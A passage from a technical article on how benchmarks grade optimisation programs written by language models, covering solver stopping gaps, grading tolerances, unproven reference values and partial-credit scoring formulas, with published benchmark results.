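The calculation doesn't use the bound, so the score is the same whether the solver proves the optimum at 310 seconds or still hasn't proved it at 600.

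The October 2026 results show how much this changes the comparison between solvers. cuOpt, from NVIDIA, runs on graphics processors.

| Solver | Found a solution (of 233) | Proved the optimum | Median primal integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuOpt | 232 | 86 | 0.0048 |
| HiGHS | 217 | 128 | 0.0374 |
| SCIP | 207 | 82 | 0.0622 |
| CBC | 191 | 77 | 0.1012 |

A solver would score 0.0048 if it found nothing for about 1.4 seconds and then held the best known solution for the rest of the ten minutes. cuOpt did at least this well on half of the problems, but it proved the optimum on only 37%. A grader that accepted only an optimal status would reject 146 of the 232 runs in which cuOpt found a solution and rank HiGHS above cuOpt.

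The primal integral isn't enough to grade a language model's program. In MIPfeas every solver works on the same correct problem, so a lower cost means a better plan. But a candidate program that left out a constraint of the delivery problem might return a cost of 900, and the formula would give it a penalty of −0.1, which is better than a perfect score. The grader would have to check each plan's feasibility first, and it would need a record of when the solver found each incumbent. GAMS collects this record while the solver is running. A grader that saved such a record during the run, along with the plans, could still check those plans after killing the program.

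### Whether a slow model should fail

There is a good case for treating slowness as a modelling fault. A much slower model is worse for most purposes, such as when a company needs tonight's delivery plan by six o'clock, and the cause is often something an expert would have avoided. GPT-5.5's slowest correct program in EfficientOpt took 4,071 seconds, compared with 16 for the expert reference. The task was designed around symmetry, where identical items can swap places without changing the plan and a solver may waste time searching the swapped versions. Li and colleagues argue that evaluations should cover computational efficiency as well as correctness.

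A time limit is a crude way to detect this fault because some problems are slow for everybody. Kimi K2.6's slowest correct program took 4,324 seconds on a task where the expert reference took 2,905. A one-hour limit would pass the expert's program and fail Kimi's, although Kimi's took only about 1.5 times as long. Just reordering the constraints of neos18 changed SCIP's time by a factor of 4.5. EfficientOpt's review rules allow for a conventional reference that exceeds its time or memory budget, but a candidate that wrote the same model would fail.

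The result also depends on which time the grader measures. On the shift-scheduling task, Kimi's program needed 566 seconds of solver time and Qwen 3.5 122B's needed 2. With the time to build the optimisation models included, the totals were 573 and 550 seconds. Both programs would meet a ten-minute limit on total time, but only Qwen's would meet a five-minute limit on solver time.

Benchmarks should therefore report speed separately unless the task itself sets a deadline. If an unfinished run returns a feasible plan that matches a proven reference, the candidate has solved the problem correctly. If the bound or incumbent contradicts the reference, as candidate C's bound does, the model is wrong. Otherwise, the grader should record the result as undecided or run the model for longer.

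When the word problem gives a deadline, the grader should enforce it and judge the plan available by then. A courier who has to leave in five minutes needs a short route before leaving, and a proof of optimality an hour later is no help.

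## How close to the reference value is close enough

Even a run that finishes well within its time limit can end slightly off the optimum, because the solver stops once it reaches a preset optimality gap. A grader with a tolerance tighter than this gap will reject some correct candidates, and one with a very loose tolerance will accept wrong ones.

### What solvers mean by "optimal"

Gurobi's *MIPGap* gives a default stopping gap of 0.0001, or 0.01% of the incumbent's value. Solvers also have an absolute stopping gap, which limits the distance between the incumbent and the bound in the objective's own units. The run ends when either limit is met. The other defaults below come from Gurobi's *MIPGapAbs*, an older CPLEX manual by ILOG, IBM's *absolute MIP gap tolerance*, the HiGHS list of options, and *scip setting absolute tolerance*, a forum answer that quotes SCIP's parameters.

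| Solver | Relative stopping gap | Absolute stopping gap | Status on reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 | OPTIMAL |
| CPLEX | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | OPTIMAL_TOL |
| HiGHS | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | kOptimal |
| SCIP | 0 | 0 | GAPLIMIT, if the user sets a gap |

The Gurobi figures are for versions 10 and 11, and CPLEX's absolute gap is for version 12.9, so it's worth checking the defaults in the installed version. Orx.MathProg's *ScipParams Structure*, which documents a C# interface to SCIP, also gives both SCIP defaults as zero.

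A script can change these settings. The commercial solver Xpress also has a default of 0.0001, but its maker, FICO, shows how to stop a search within 5% of the optimum by setting the limit to 0.05. Xpress then labels the final solution optimal. If a language model copied this setting to save time, its "optimal" value might be 5% off, with the same status as after a complete search. CP-SAT also returns OPTIMAL when it reaches a gap limit, but according to Google OR-Tools, the user can still read the best bound, and a grader should do so to see the actual gap.

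Solvers don't use a stopping gap of this kind for linear programs, but they do use small tolerances. IBM's *CPLEX Parameters Reference* gives the simplex method's default optimality tolerance as 0.000001. CPLEX may therefore ignore a variable that would improve the objective by less than that per unit. If the variable could rise by 1,000 units, the loss would be less than 0.001, which rarely matters to a grader.

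### When the grader is stricter than the solver

Suppose a freight company's cheapest plan costs 1,000,000. A candidate's solver has found a plan costing 1,000,080 and has raised its bound to 1,000,000. The solver gap is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}080 - 1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}080} \approx 0.00008.$$

This gap is below 0.0001, so Gurobi stops and returns OPTIMAL. A grader with a relative tolerance of 0.000001 allows a difference of 1 from the reference. The candidate is off by 80, so the grader rejects it, although the model is correct and the solver worked as configured.

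The stopping gap limits how large this difference can get. In a minimisation problem with positive values, let $v$ be the incumbent, $b$ the bound, $z^*$ the true optimum and $\varepsilon$ the stopping gap. The run ends when $v - b \le \varepsilon v$, and the optimum always lies between $b$ and $v$. Together these give

$$z^* \le v \le \frac{z^*}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

For the freight company, a solver with the default gap must return a value between 1,000,000 and about 1,000,100. Any error is on the same side of the optimum, so two such solvers can differ by at most one stopping gap, or about 100.

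If the benchmark's maintainers also used a default gap, the stored reference may be less accurate than the candidate's value. If the stored reference is 1,000,080 and the true optimum is 1,000,000, a strict grader would reject a candidate that returned the true optimum.

Many runs don't have this problem. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that the gap tends to shrink in jumps, so a run can end with a solution much better than the limit requires.

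The conflict is also more likely to affect newer, larger benchmarks, because solvers usually close the gap completely on small problems. In the paper that introduced MIPLIB-NL, Li and colleagues report that problems in most earlier benchmarks often have only 4 to 120 variables and constraints, compared with 1,000 to a million or more in industrial models. Nobody seems to have counted how often the conflict occurs.

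One remedy is to set a smaller gap in the solver. EfficientOpt required a gap of zero when running its five fine-tuned models, which removes the conflict but makes timeouts more likely. Gurobi advises against a zero gap in real applications because computers work with limited precision and the last part of the proof of optimality can take a very long time. A gap of 0.0000001, a tenth of the strict grader's tolerance, would also be small enough. If the candidate's script runs the solver, the prompt has to specify this setting, because the language model isn't otherwise given the grader's tolerance.

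### When the tolerance lets wrong models through

The opposite error is easiest to see when the answer is a small whole number. A drinks company has to ship 1,930 plastic bottles and 20 glass ones in crates that hold 50 bottles each, and the glass bottles must travel separately. The plastic bottles need 39 crates and the glass ones need one more, so the minimum is 40.

A candidate model that omits the rule about packing glass separately puts all 1,950 bottles together and returns 39 crates. Another also separates the 1,010 plastic bottles of still water from the 920 of sparkling, which the problem doesn't require. It uses 21 crates for still water, 19 for sparkling and 1 for glass, so it returns 41. A 5% tolerance on the reference value of 40 allows a difference of 2, so both wrong models pass. Both fail at 1%, which allows a difference of only 0.4.

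A 1% tolerance can accept wrong answers even when the numbers are larger. The carmaker with 81 hours of labour can earn at most 2,020 from whole cars, but a candidate that leaves out the whole-car requirement gets 2,025 with a plan that includes half an SUV. The two values differ by 0.25%, so a grader with a 1% tolerance would accept that plan.

### The tolerances that benchmarks use

Tolerances in published work differ by a factor of 50,000. The table applies three of them to four answers discussed earlier. A fair grader would accept the first two, which differ from the reference value because of a solver's stopping gap and a rounded reference, and reject the last two, which come from wrong models.

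| Used in | Tolerance | 1,000,080 for 1,000,000 | 33.3333 for 33.33 | 2,025 for 2,020 | 39 for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) | 5% | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| *Canonical Intermediate Representation* (2026) | 1% | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| EfficientOpt (2026) | 0.0001% | reject | reject | reject | reject |

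None of the three gets all four right. A tolerance of 0.1% would, but it would fail on other problems, such as one where a missing constraint changes the value by only 0.05%.

EfficientOpt's tolerance is less harsh in practice than it looks here, because its maintainers verified their reference values and, for the fine-tuned models, didn't let the solver stop at 1,000,080. The same tolerance would be harsher in a benchmark that stored rounded values and let each script use its solver's default settings.

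Some benchmarks leave the choice of tolerance to whoever runs the test. The public description of *IndustryOR* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states no tolerance, so two teams could grade identical outputs and publish different scores. *MM-OptBench* (Li and colleagues) requires the value to match "within the specified numerical tolerance". Its satisfiability problems need no tolerance because they ask only for an assignment that satisfies every constraint, and the grader checks that the returned assignment is complete and does so.

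A team can check how much its tolerance matters by saving the returned values and grading them again at 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.0001%. This takes seconds because no solver has to run. If the scores barely move, the choice doesn't matter much. If they move noticeably, somebody should read the answers that changed grade, because the totals don't show whether the looser tolerance accepted correct models or wrong ones. FrontierOR includes a sensitivity test for its own threshold.

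The reference errors in older benchmarks complicate the choice of tolerance. If the author of the crate problem forgot the rule about glass and stored 39, a correct candidate that returned 40 would pass with a 5% tolerance but fail with a 1% tolerance. The 5% tolerance would also pass every candidate that made the author's mistake, which is a reason to correct the reference rather than widen the tolerance.

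### Setting a tolerance for each problem

A tolerance has to be wide enough for correct candidates and too narrow for wrong ones. Let $e$ be the largest relative error that a correct candidate can show through no fault of its model, which is the stopping gap plus any rounding. Let $\delta$ be the relative distance from the true optimum to the closest value that a plausible wrong model would have as its optimum. The solver can stop early on the wrong model too, which may bring its value closer to the reference by as much as $e$. The tolerance $\tau$ should therefore satisfy

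$$e < \tau < \delta - e.$$

Such a tolerance exists only if $\delta$ is more than twice $e$. For the carmaker, $\delta$ is 0.25% because of the half SUV, and $e$ is at most 0.01% with a default stopping gap, so any tolerance between 0.01% and 0.24% works. For the crates, $\delta$ is 2.5%, so even a tolerance of 2% would work.

A benchmark's maintainers can estimate $\delta$ by deliberately introducing likely errors into the reference model. They can remove one constraint at a time, drop the whole-number requirement, or swap two parameters, then solve each version. The closest value that differs from the reference gives the estimate, which is not exact because nobody can list every wrong model. They need to do this only once, and can then store a separate tolerance with each reference value instead of using one for the whole benchmark.

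Some damaged versions will have exactly the same optimum as the reference. In the carmaker problem with 80 hours, for example, adding an invented limit of 40 cars leaves the optimum at 2,000. No tolerance can distinguish these versions from the reference, so the maintainers should leave them out of the estimate and change the problem's data if they want to catch them.

### When no tolerance works

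Suppose the freight company's drivers must take rest breaks, and a model that ignores this rule has an optimum of 999,950. Then $\delta$ is 0.005%, less than the default stopping gap of 0.01%. Any tolerance wide enough to accept a correct run that ended at 1,000,080 would also accept the model without rest breaks.

The best solution is a smaller stopping gap. With a gap of 0.001%, a correct candidate would return at most about 1,000,010 and the wrong one at most about 999,960. A tolerance of 0.002% would accept values from 999,980 to 1,000,020, so the correct candidate would pass and the wrong one would fail.

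If the solver can't reach that gap in a reasonable time, the direction of the error still provides some evidence. In a minimisation problem, stopping early can only give a value above the optimum, while leaving out a constraint can only lower the optimum or leave it unchanged. If the reference is a proven optimum, the grader can therefore allow the full stopping gap above it and almost nothing below it. With a range from 999,999 to 1,000,100, the grader would accept the candidate at 1,000,080 and reject the one at 999,950.

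This is only a partial solution. The solver might also stop early on the wrong model and return 1,000,020, which passes. A model with an extra constraint also gives a value that is too high, like the candidate that used 41 crates. And the reference has to be the true optimum. If it is 80 too high, the grader will reject correct candidates because their values are below it.

The allowance below the reference can't be exactly zero either, because solvers accept small violations of the constraints. HiGHS allows violations of up to 0.0000001 by default. An hour of labour is worth 25 to the carmaker, so exceeding the labour limit by that much could add 0.0000025 to revenue.

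The same kind of violation can occasionally change the answer completely. By default, HiGHS treats a variable as whole if it is within 0.000001 of a whole number. Suppose opening a warehouse costs 50,000, and a model limits shipments to $x \le 1{,}000{,}000\,z$ pallets, where $z$ is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. With $z = 0.000001$, the solver could count the warehouse as closed while shipping one pallet from it, at a cost of 0.05 instead of 50,000. Presolve may well catch a case this simple, but in a bigger model the error can survive. A wider grading tolerance won't help, because the returned plan is impossible. Replacing the 1,000,000 with the largest shipment that could occur usually prevents the error.

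When neither the stopping gap nor the direction of the error settles whether an answer is correct, the grader has to check the plan as well as its cost. The plan at 999,950 has a driver working without a break, which a feasibility checker would catch whatever the tolerance. If the candidate returned only a number, the fair choice is to leave it ungraded.

### Optima at or near zero

The tolerances so far have been relative, meaning the grader divides the difference by the size of the reference. This fails when the reference is zero. With a fifth nurse, the hospital ward can fill every shift, so the minimum number of missing shifts is 0. A solver might return 0.0000000002 because of rounding, and a grader that divides by the reference will either crash or reject the answer.

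The relative gaps that solvers report have the same problem. Gurobi defines the gap as infinite if the incumbent is zero and the bound isn't. If the two have opposite signs, the gap can grow as the solution improves. With a bound of −10 and an incumbent of 5, the gap is 15/5, or 300%. A better solution with a value of 1 raises the gap to 11/1, or 1,100%, although the distance to the bound has shrunk from 15 to 11. ILOG recommends using the absolute gap when objective values are close to zero. CP-SAT, a Google OR-Tools solver, divides by the incumbent's size or by 1, whichever is larger, so its relative gap equals the absolute gap when the incumbent is between −1 and 1.

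A purely absolute tolerance fails in a different way, because its strictness depends on the units. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict for a cost of 1,000,000, but it would accept 0 as a minimum failure probability when the correct answer is 0.004.

The solver's absolute stopping gap can introduce an error here before grading begins. Suppose the smallest possible probability is 0.0000005 and the solver has found 0.0000009 with a bound of 0. The gap between the value found and the bound is below 0.000001, the default limit in HiGHS and CPLEX, so both would report 0.0000009 as optimal even though it is 80% too high. Gurobi would continue because its default limit is 10,000 times smaller.

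Graders can combine the two kinds of tolerance. For a returned value $v$ and a reference $r$, the test is

$$|v - r| \le \max(\alpha, \; \tau |r|),$$

where $\alpha$ is the absolute tolerance and $\tau$ the relative one. The absolute part takes over when the reference is small. It should be smaller than any difference that matters in the word problem, such as one cent for a price or a tenth of a shift for the ward.

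A value can also be close to zero because two large amounts nearly cancel. If a firm has revenue of 500,000 and costs of 499,990, its profit is 10. An error of one part in a million in the costs changes the profit by about 0.5, or 5%. In this case, the maintainers should consider the size of the revenue and costs when choosing $\alpha$.

Adding a constant has the reverse effect. Google OR-Tools warns that shifting the objective can greatly change the relative gap. Suppose a courier firm pays a fixed rent of 1,000,000 and its best routes cost 200 in fuel. A plan that costs 300 in fuel is 50% worse on fuel alone. With the rent included, it is only 0.01% worse, and both the solver and a grader with a 1% tolerance will treat it as optimal. A candidate that leaves out the rent may find the best routes but return 200 against a reference of 1,000,200. If the word problem doesn't make clear whether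 the rent counts, the benchmark should store both values or remove the constant.

### Digits lost in printing

The feed mix costs 33.333… per sack, but the value on file is 33.33, so a strict comparison would reject the correct answer. Rounding to two decimals can move a value by up to 0.005. An error that large is within a relative tolerance of 0.000001 only if the value is at least 5,000, and within a tolerance of 1% if the value is at least 0.5.

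The candidate's script can also lose digits. Python's general number format keeps six significant digits, so a script that uses it prints 1,234,567 as 1.23457e+06. This is 3 too high, or about 2.4 parts in a million, and EfficientOpt's tolerance would reject it. A grader avoids this problem if it reads the value directly from the solver. Otherwise, the prompt should ask for the unrounded value.

If a benchmark has stored rounded references, its maintainers can recalculate them at full precision. If that isn't possible, they can at least widen the absolute tolerance to half a unit in the last stored digit, so that the range for 33.33 runs from 33.325 to 33.335. If a script also rounds to two decimals, the tolerance needs to increase by another 0.005.

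### Objectives that can only be whole numbers

Many objectives count things, such as crates, vehicles or missing shifts. If every feasible plan has a whole-number value, any two different values are at least 1 apart. When the returned value is very close to a whole number, the grader can therefore round it and require an exact match. For the crates, this accepts 39.9999999996 and rejects 39 and 41. The script must round too, because Python's int function cuts off the decimals and would turn 39.9999999996 into 39.

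Whole-number values also make optimality easier to prove. If the drinks company's solver drops the whole-number requirement, the plastic bottles need 38.6 crates and the glass ones 0.4. This gives a bound of exactly 39, which doesn't rule out a plan with 39 crates. Once the solver establishes that the plastic bottles alone need at least 39, the bound rises to 39.4. No plan can use a fraction of a crate, so any bound above 39 proves that at least 40 are necessary. If the run stopped there with an incumbent of 40, the gap would be 1.5%, but the bound would already prove that 40 is optimal for the candidate's model. The grader only needs to check that the bound is clearly above 39, because 39.0000000001 may be a rounding error.

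Google OR-Tools states the general rule that, with a whole-number objective, any absolute gap below 1 gives a true optimum. A relative stopping gap of 0.0001 therefore can't hide an error in a whole-number optimum below 10,000, since 0.01% of such a value is less than 1. For larger values, a script can set the relative gap to zero and the absolute gap to 0.99. If all the freight company's costs are whole numbers, its solver would then continue past 1,000,080 and stop once it had a plan costing 1,000,000 and a bound above 999,999.01. That avoids most of the extra work of closing the gap completely.

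Possible objective values can be more than 1 apart. A sedan brings in 20 and an SUV 50, so the revenue from whole cars is always a multiple of 10. The first bound in the carmaker's problem was 2,025, so whole cars could bring in at most 2,020. A grader given the prices could therefore have accepted 2,020 as soon as the solver found the plan, without waiting for the second branch.

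## When the reference itself is not proven optimal

A tolerance check only measures how far a candidate's value is from the reference. If the reference is the optimum, a small distance means a good solution. But for many large problems nobody has proved an optimum, so the benchmark stores the best known solution. A candidate can then be far from the reference because it is better, or close to the reference and still far from the optimum.

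### Where unproven references come from

On very large problems, solvers can often find good solutions without being able to prove that they are optimal. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark based on problems from operations research papers, a typical large instance (one set of data for a problem) has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. At that size, an hour is often too short to prove optimality.

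Some unproven references are the product of much more work than others. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects test instances for eight classic problems, including tours of up to 10 million cities. The team took best-known values from research papers and competition leaderboards and checked them with leading solvers. Where the published value was missing or outdated, they ran a solver for up to two hours and kept its best solution. Coming within 1% of a reference may therefore be much less impressive if it comes from a two-hour run than if it is a record that researchers have been trying to improve for decades.

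MIPLIB-NL avoids grading against unproven references by leaving its fifteen open instances out of the scores. A benchmark of large problems would lose much of its content if it did the same.

### Solutions without bounds

A heuristic is a method that looks for good solutions without proving how good they are. For the courier, it might start with a route that always goes to the nearest unvisited address, then try reversing one stretch of the route at a time and keep every change that makes it shorter. When no reversal helps, the program stops. It might have found a 412 km route, but it has no bound to rule out one of 411 km. There is also no solver status, so if the script prints "optimal", it means only that the search has ended.

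A heuristic spends no time proving a bound, which can be a large advantage when time is short. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested programs on 36 problems with a limit of ten seconds per instance, too short to solve most instances exactly. On a scale where 1 means matching the best-known value, general models written for Gurobi averaged 0.32, while the best programs developed by a language model averaged 0.84. Gurobi's average includes a zero for every instance that failed or ran out of time, so the difference does not reflect solution quality alone.

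Heuristics sometimes beat the best-known values too. The conference version of *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs written by language models beat them on three of the 36 problems. In Feng and colleagues' tests, one such program beat a leading vehicle-routing solver, itself a heuristic, on the hard instances.

The results are uneven, however. Across all eight of Feng and colleagues' hard sets, the three methods that used language models to write programs had average gaps of 19% to 31%. In one *FrontierOR* task, a traveller must collect as much prize money as possible within a travel limit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a local search that collected 7% to 20% less than the reference. Claude Fable 5 used a heuristic to find a starting tour, had Gurobi improve it, and came within 0.01% of the reference on all five instances.

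### Keeping the sign of the gap

*FrontierOR* contains 180 tasks, each with one tiny instance and five large ones. The language model receives a plain-language description and the input and output formats, and writes a complete program. It doesn't receive the reference model or its solutions, which fifteen researchers checked against the original papers.

The team produced the references by running its own Gurobi models for up to an hour on one processor core. Of the 900 large-instance references, 471 (52.3%) are incumbents without proof of optimality. Their median gap, where available, is 24.3%. In a minimisation problem, the true optimum could therefore be up to about a quarter below the objective value of a typical unproven reference.

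The benchmark compares values with a signed gap:

$$g = d \, \frac{f - f^{G}}{\max(|f^{G}|, \epsilon)},$$

where $f$ is the candidate's value and $f^{G}$ is Gurobi's. The factor $d$ is 1 for minimisation and −1 for maximisation, and the small positive number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A positive gap means that the candidate is worse than the reference, and a negative gap means that it is better. A feasible solution passes the quality test if $g \le 0.01$, so it may be at most 1% worse but any amount better.

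Suppose a minimisation problem has a reference of 500 and a bound of 380, which is a solver gap of 24%. One candidate returns a plan costing 470. Its signed gap is

$$\frac{470 - 500}{500} = -6\%,$$

so it passes. A symmetric test ignores the sign, sees a difference of 6% and rejects the plan. Another candidate returns a plan costing 505, which is 1% worse than the reference, and passes both tests. But the optimum could be as low as 380, and then this plan would be

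$$\frac{505 - 380}{380} \approx 33\%$$

too expensive. The symmetric test has rejected the better plan and accepted the worse one. The signed test accepts both, which is fair as a comparison with Gurobi but says little about their distance from the optimum.

If the 470 plan is feasible, the optimum can't be above 470, and the plan at 505 is at least 7% above the optimum. The maintainers could then make 470 the new reference. Later candidates would face a harder test, so the maintainers would have to regrade the earlier ones or publish the two sets of scores separately.

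A signed test is only safe if the grader has the plan, because 470 might be a real improvement or the result of a missing constraint. *FrontierOR* runs a feasibility checker on every returned solution and recalculates the objective from the decisions, so a plan with an objective of 520 can't pass as 470. A grader with only the number could reject 370, which is below the bound, but couldn't tell whether 470 is valid.

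The reference's bound can also show how close a heuristic's plan is to optimal. The solver that produced the reference proved that no plan can cost less than 380, so a feasible plan that costs 383 is within 0.8% of the optimum, even though the heuristic didn't prove this itself.

### What the 39% measures

Claude Fable 5 has the highest success rate in *FrontierOR*, at 39%. To count as a success, a program must return a feasible solution, come within 1% of Gurobi's value or beat it, and take no longer than Gurobi did. The table shows how much each condition lowers the success rate for six of the twelve models. The last column replaces Gurobi with specialised algorithms from the original papers, which the team reimplemented.

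| Model | Feasible | Also within 1% of Gurobi, or better | Also at least as fast | Success against specialised algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47% | 38% | 25% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 35% | 23% | 17% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 9% | 8% | 4% | 5% |

Claude Fable 5 finds a good solution 60% of the time, but about a third of those solutions fail only because Gurobi was faster. On the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, it finds a good solution 53% of the time and passes 51% of the time. Gurobi uses nearly its whole hour on most of those tasks, so a program that finishes in time is rarely slower.

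The team also calculated the scores with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Raising the threshold from 0% to 10% increased the share of good solutions by an average of 6.9 percentage points (0.8 to 12.6, depending on the model) and the success rate by an average of 5.1 points. Even at 10%, the best success rate was 42.8% on all tasks and 58.4% on the hardest 50.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in first and second place throughout, but some models below them changed places. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher success rate than GPT-5.3-Codex at 0% (23.1% against 22.3%) but a lower one at 10% (27.6% against 28.4%).

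A threshold of 0% requires a program to match or beat Gurobi. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate at the usual 1% threshold is 25%, and roughly nine-tenths of those successes also meet the 0% threshold. A symmetric test would reject successes that beat Gurobi by more than 1%. The published results don't include the number of such successes, but on the hardest tasks, eight of the twelve models produced feasible solutions that were better on average than Gurobi's. Kimi K3's average advantage was about 17%, though this covers only the 78 of 250 instances where its program returned a usable solution.

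This test shows that the choice of threshold matters little, but it leaves the references unchanged. If Gurobi had run for a day instead of an hour, some references would probably have improved, and some candidates that now pass would fail. The comparison with specialised algorithms gives some idea of how much the reference can matter. Grading against those algorithms lowers the average success rate across the twelve models from 20.0% to 13.7% and moves GPT-5.3-Codex ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 into second place.

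Most of that drop comes from speed. The share of Claude Fable 5's solutions that meet the quality test falls only from 60% to 58%. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's share falls from 36% to 26%, which suggests that some of Gurobi's references there were easy to match. The specialised algorithms are also imperfect references. They came within 1% of Gurobi or beat it on only 79% of all instances, and the team warns that its versions may differ from the originals.

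The tiny instances don't rely on weak references, because Gurobi can typically solve them in seconds. A program must return a feasible solution on them within 10% of the reference before it can attempt the large instances. One program by Claude Opus 4.6 returned 2,481 on a tiny delivery problem where Gurobi found 1,396. Its constraints required each of two neighbouring stops to come before the other, so it could never use the road between them. A similar mistake might have gone unnoticed on a large instance with a weak reference.

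### Partial credit

A graded score can show improvement that a pass mark misses because the result stays on the same side of it. For one inventory and delivery task in *FrontierOR*, a language model repeatedly revised its program using feedback from one instance. The average gap on the other four instances fell from 34.3% to 7.0%, but the success rate stayed at zero because none of the four came within 1%.

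Feng and colleagues use the gap itself as the score. For a candidate's cost $c$ and a best-known cost $c^*$, they calculate

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|c - c^*|}{\max(|c|, |c^*|)}.$$

Sun and colleagues divide the smaller absolute value by the larger:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(|c|, |c^*|)}{\max(|c|, |c^*|)}.$$

If the two values have the same sign, this score is exactly 1 minus the gap, so the two benchmarks measure the same thing in opposite directions. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark of nine problems from fields such as chip design and airline scheduling, instead gives each feasible solution a quality of

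$$\text{quality} = \min\left(1, \frac{c^*}{c}\right),$$

where $c^*$ is the cost of an expert's solution. The next table applies these formulas to a problem with a reference of 500. It also includes a continuous measure that *FrontierOR* reports alongside its pass rates, which uses the same denominator as Feng and colleagues but keeps the sign, so that positive values mean an improvement.

| Candidate | FrontierCO gap (0 is best) | CO-Bench score (1 is best) | HeuriGym quality (1 is best) | FrontierOR continuous measure |
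|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 6.0% | 0.94 | 1 | +0.06 |
| 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 505 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 600 | 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Infeasible | 100% | 0 | left out, but lowers the yield | left out |

Under the first two formulas, the plan at 470 scores worse than the plan at 505. Sun and colleagues present the three problems where programs surpassed the best-known solutions as a notable result, but their formula, as published, would have lowered those solutions' scores. Keeping the sign, capping the score at 1 or updating the reference would fix this. The penalty in GAMS's primal integral has the same form but keeps its sign.

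*HeuriGym* caps the score at 1, so a candidate with a cost of 470 scores the same as one that only matches the reference cost of 500. *HeuriGym* also suggests an uncapped version, which would give the first candidate 1.06. This rewards candidates for beating the reference, but it also lets one weak reference distort the average. If the expert's cost was 1,000 on an instance where 500 is easy to reach, a candidate that reached 500 would score 2, which could make up for several poor results elsewhere.

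The absolute values make scores misleading when an objective can change sign. Suppose the best-known plan has a net cost of 10, and a candidate finds one with a net cost of −10, meaning a profit. Sun and colleagues' formula gives the new plan a score of 1, the same as for matching the best-known plan. Feng and colleagues set the gap to 100% whenever the signs differ, so the better plan gets the same score as an infeasible one.

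The benchmarks also penalise infeasible answers differently. Suppose a program matches the reference on five of ten instances and returns infeasible solutions on the rest. Sun and colleagues would give it 0.5, and Feng and colleagues an average gap of 50%. *HeuriGym* calculates the average quality from the five feasible solutions, which is 1, and the yield, which is the share of feasible solutions, or 0.5. With its default weighting, it combines them as

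$$\frac{2 \times \text{quality} \times \text{yield}}{\text{quality} + \text{yield}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1.5} \approx 0.67.$$

Of the nine language models the benchmark tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest combined score, 0.62. The benchmark also reports quality and yield separately for each problem, because a program that finds mediocre plans everywhere can get the same combined score as one that finds excellent plans half the time.

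### Does a request for the optimum include the proof?

Suppose a benchmark task is to find the shortest possible route, and the reference route of 412 km is proven optimal. If a candidate uses a heuristic and returns a feasible route of 412 km, people can reasonably disagree about whether it has done the task.

The argument against accepting the heuristic's route is that "shortest possible" means no other route is shorter, and the heuristic hasn't proved that. EfficientOpt follows this view in practice by requiring an optimal status. The objection is stronger if somebody will use the program again. A heuristic that finds the best route today might return one that is 10% too long tomorrow, and the driver couldn't tell from its output, whereas a solver that stopped early would at least report its gap.

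*FrontierOR* describes a heuristic that did well on one instance and badly on others. A language model revised a program for assigning ships to berths and cut its gap on the development instance from 9.5% to 2.5%, but on three of the four instances it hadn't seen, the gap rose above 1%. Finding out whether a program is reliable requires testing it on more instances, because a proof of optimality for one instance doesn't show that it will finish on the next.

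The case for accepting the route is that the driver would take the same roads with or without a second proof. If the benchmark has no proof, requiring one from the candidate sets a standard that the reference doesn't meet. In *FrontierOR*, 471 of the references would fail that requirement. *HeuriGym* accepts any feasible solution and scores its quality, on the grounds that people often prefer heuristics for large problems because exact methods don't scale.

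The second argument is more convincing when the task is to make a decision, as it is in most of these benchmarks. It doesn't work when somebody needs the proof itself. A public body that auctions contracts may have to show a losing bidder that no cheaper combination of bids existed. A heuristic also can't prove to the hospital ward that no rota exists, because it could fail to find one that does.

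The wording of the task often settles the matter. With a reference of 500 and a bound of 380:

- "Find the cheapest plan you can in five minutes" asks for a plan. The grader should accept the one at 470 without any proof, and score it by its cost.
- "Is there a plan that costs less than 480?" needs only one example for a yes, and the 470 plan provides it. A no would need a bound of at least 480, which a heuristic can't supply.
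- "Find a plan within 5% of the optimum" needs a bound, but the candidate doesn't have to produce it. Any feasible plan costing up to 399 qualifies, because 399 is 5% above 380. The plan at 470 might also qualify, but nobody can show that yet.
- "What is the minimum cost?" asks for a fact. The grader can reject 500 once it has checked the 470 plan, but it can't confirm that 470 is the answer.
- "Prove that your plan is optimal" requires a certificate, and an equally good plan without one is incomplete.

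Ordinary instructions to "minimise" or "find the shortest" are less clear, and the time limit may be the best guide to what they mean. Carnegie Mellon University's *CO-Bench* website describes the travelling salesman task as finding "the shortest possible tour", but programs get ten seconds per instance. Hardly any program could prove a tour optimal in that time, so the phrase can only sensibly mean the shortest tour the program can find before the limit.

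A benchmark can remove the doubt by stating in the prompt whether the answer needs a proof of optimality. It can also have the program label its answer as "proven optimal" or "best found". The accurate label for the plan at 470 would be "best found", and if the program claimed "proven optimal" instead, the grader could record the false claim without rejecting a good plan.

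## What wrongful rejections do to scores and to training

The courier's program loses a single mark for one wrongful rejection. Across a whole benchmark, such errors lower some systems' scores much more than others'. If developers use the same kind of grader to train a language model, the model learns to avoid whatever the grader rejects.

### From the true pass rate to the published one

Let $p$ be a system's true pass rate, the share of its programs that are correct. Let $\beta$ be the false rejection rate, the share of correct programs that the grader fails, and $\alpha$ the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that it passes. The published score is then

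$$p(1 - \beta) + (1 - p)\alpha.$$

With $p = 0.60$, $\beta = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, this gives

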